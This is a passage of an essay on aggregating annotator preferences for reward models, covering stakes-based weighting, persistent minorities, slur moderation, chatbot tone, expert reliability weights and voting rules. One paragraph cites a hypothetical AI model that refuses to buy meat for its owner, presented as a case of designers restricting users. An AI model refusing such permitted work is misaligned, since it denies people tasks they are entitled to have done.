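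The hardest premise to defend is that the developer can measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie stakes to people's interests under a theory of social justice, so strong feelings alone are not enough. People who disagree about justice will therefore disagree about the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that it is possible to know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer, so someone who can measure stakes may still have to ask them which option is best. That is a good argument, but it leaves the developer with a great deal of discretion.

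Another rule would reduce that discretion. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby describe a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets each person divide it among the decisions that affect them. For example, an annotator with a fixed number of points could put most of them toward decisions about slurs and accept less influence over tone. Annotators would have equal influence overall, but not on each prompt.

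### A group that loses every time

People who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result, partly because they can expect to win on other issues. A group that is outvoted on nearly every prompt cannot expect this. If a developer owes every group a reason to accept the outcome, it owes this group something more, such as extra weight or a proportional share of the outcomes.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that members of a persistent minority have less power than members of the majority, who can count on others to vote the same way. He concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

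*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) disputes this with an extreme case. In a series of votes on white supremacy, 2,000,001 white voters always vote in favour and 1,000,000 Black voters always vote against. The Black voters plainly have a complaint. But no single voter of either race could have changed the result by voting differently, so no white voter has noticeably more voting power than a Black voter. If being outnumbered did reduce a person's power, libertarians and Bolsheviks would deserve compensation too. Abizadeh limits his argument to groups defined by social position, such as race or language, but Ingham and Kolodny see nothing in the argument about power that justifies the limit.

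The objection is especially relevant to reward models because some methods identify groups from annotators' choices. A cluster of annotators who want every answer in capital letters would lose constantly, and a worst-group objective could give them a lot of weight. To exclude them, a developer has to explain why some losses matter more than others. One explanation Ingham and Kolodny mention for the Black voters' complaint is that the resulting policies oppress them. On that view, the strength of a group's claim depends mainly on what it loses rather than on how often it loses.

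### A rule for slurs aimed at a small group

Suppose a platform trains a model to decide which posts containing a particular slur to remove. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, but the targeted group and the platform's users as a whole may have different standards. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) give two reasons to listen to the targeted group: its members are the most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience of the harm.

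Their system predicts which group a text targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. It predicted the targeted group's ratings 22% better than a model that ignored who the annotators were. This approach gives a group more influence only on texts that target it, as the argument from stakes requires.

Belonging to another minority is a poor substitute for belonging to the targeted group. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that transgender women were especially sensitive to hate aimed at gay, lesbian and bisexual people, but that atheists and young adults underestimated hate aimed at people with hearing or visual impairments.

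How much extra weight the group needs depends on how united it is. Suppose the group makes up 5% of users and 80% of its members want a certain kind of post removed, while 55% of everyone else want it to stay. If all users have equal influence, the post stays, because 53% of them want that. Removal wins if each member of the group has more than 3.2 times as much at stake as anyone else. If only 55% of the group wanted removal, each member would need to have more than 19 times as much at stake.

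Chance and colleagues found low agreement about reclaimed slurs, which suggests that real groups may be closer to the second case. Removing more posts can also silence the people the rule is meant to protect. The language models tested in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) overwhelmingly mistook reclaimed slurs for harmful speech.

There is still a good case for giving a group more weight than its population share on posts that attack it, because its members have far more to lose than most people who would keep the posts. When members reclaim a slur, considering context may help more than giving them extra weight. Chance and colleagues found that annotators' decisions to report a post were associated with whether the slur was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. A rule that considers both could protect members of the group from abuse without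 removing posts in which they use the word about themselves.

### The tone of everyday answers

There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and few people have much at stake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends the extension role for this choice, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like, because companies have a right to decide how their products sound.

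If a developer wants the default tone to suit its users, the sampling argument supports weighting annotator groups to match the user population. None of the other arguments justifies giving underrepresented groups more weight than that in ordinary cases. Users who dislike the default get it in every answer, but a tone setting would solve that problem without taking anything from the majority.

The complaint is stronger if users can't avoid the system. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its owner isn't coerced if they can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. But if that assistant became the standard way to shop, its designers could restrict what people are free to do. Similarly, a tone that confuses or alienates some users matters little if the chatbot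 is one of many, but much more if it is the only one that handles benefit claims. Those users would then have a real stake in the decision, and the company's preferences would count for less.

### A factual medical question

When annotators judge the right dose of a medicine, their answers are evidence about a fact, so reward models should weight those answers by the annotators' reliability, not by their group's share of the population.

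Condorcet's jury theorem describes when majority voting is reliable. If 101 annotators judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each annotator is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in practice, and that advocates of expert rule can apply it to a panel of experts.

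If reliability varies and annotators judge independently, the most accurate vote between two equally plausible answers gives someone who is right with probability p the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets about seven times the weight of an annotator who is right 60% of the time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They argue that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, but they accept that better-informed people may have more power when everybody wants the same thing.

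The overruled majority has no complaint if the answer is right, since its members wanted the right dose too, but they can complain if the developer chose the experts badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes the demographic objection to expert rule, that any test of expertise tends to select people from similar backgrounds who share biases. Pharmacists trained on studies of men might all overlook the same side effect in women. Recruiting experts with different experience is a better remedy than giving extra weight to women who know nothing about the drug.

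When a question is about a drug's standard dose, a developer can avoid the problem by checking a reliable reference. Annotators' values matter when the question includes a choice, such as whether a longer life is worth more severe side effects. In that case, the model can state the facts and leave the choice to the patient.

### Justifying the groups and the weights

Someone has to decide which groups to recognise, which population to match and how to turn preferences into a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve feedback on factual questions and win wider public acceptance. They warn that improvised methods may marginalise significant groups and create conflict.

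One of their examples shows that the voting rule affects who loses even when every vote counts equally. Of 23 voters, four rank three options A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B and two rank them C, B, A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, C, and transfers its votes, so A wins. Under ranked pairs, B wins. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and ranked pairs resolves such a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is the one for A over B.

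| Voting rule | Winner | Voters who rank it first | Voters who rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | 6 | 4 |
| Instant runoff | A | 8 | 11 |
| Ranked pairs | B | 9 | 8 |

An ordinary reward model with enough data would put C first, because it ranks options by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that if annotators' votes are replaced with majority verdicts before training, the model instead ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The three options tie under that rule. A routine step in preparing the data can therefore change who loses, even if the developer doesn't see it as choosing a voting rule.

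Social choice theory can show what follows from each rule, but later writers doubt that a fair procedure is enough. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, supports public participation but objects that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. It adds that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave, but not as the final standard.

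Steingrüber and Baum argue that any democratic method relies on assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. Those assumptions can't be justified by a vote that already depends on them. They suggest combining expert judgment with public input, along with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

Developers can't avoid this difficulty, but they can make their choices easier to challenge. Before training, a developer could publish the annotators' role, the target population and the reason for giving any group more than its population share. This would also guard against what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls responsibility laundering, in which designers control the outcome but present it as the judgment of experts or the public. For example, a company might adjust the weights until it liked the model's answers,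 then tell the overruled majority that the public had decided.
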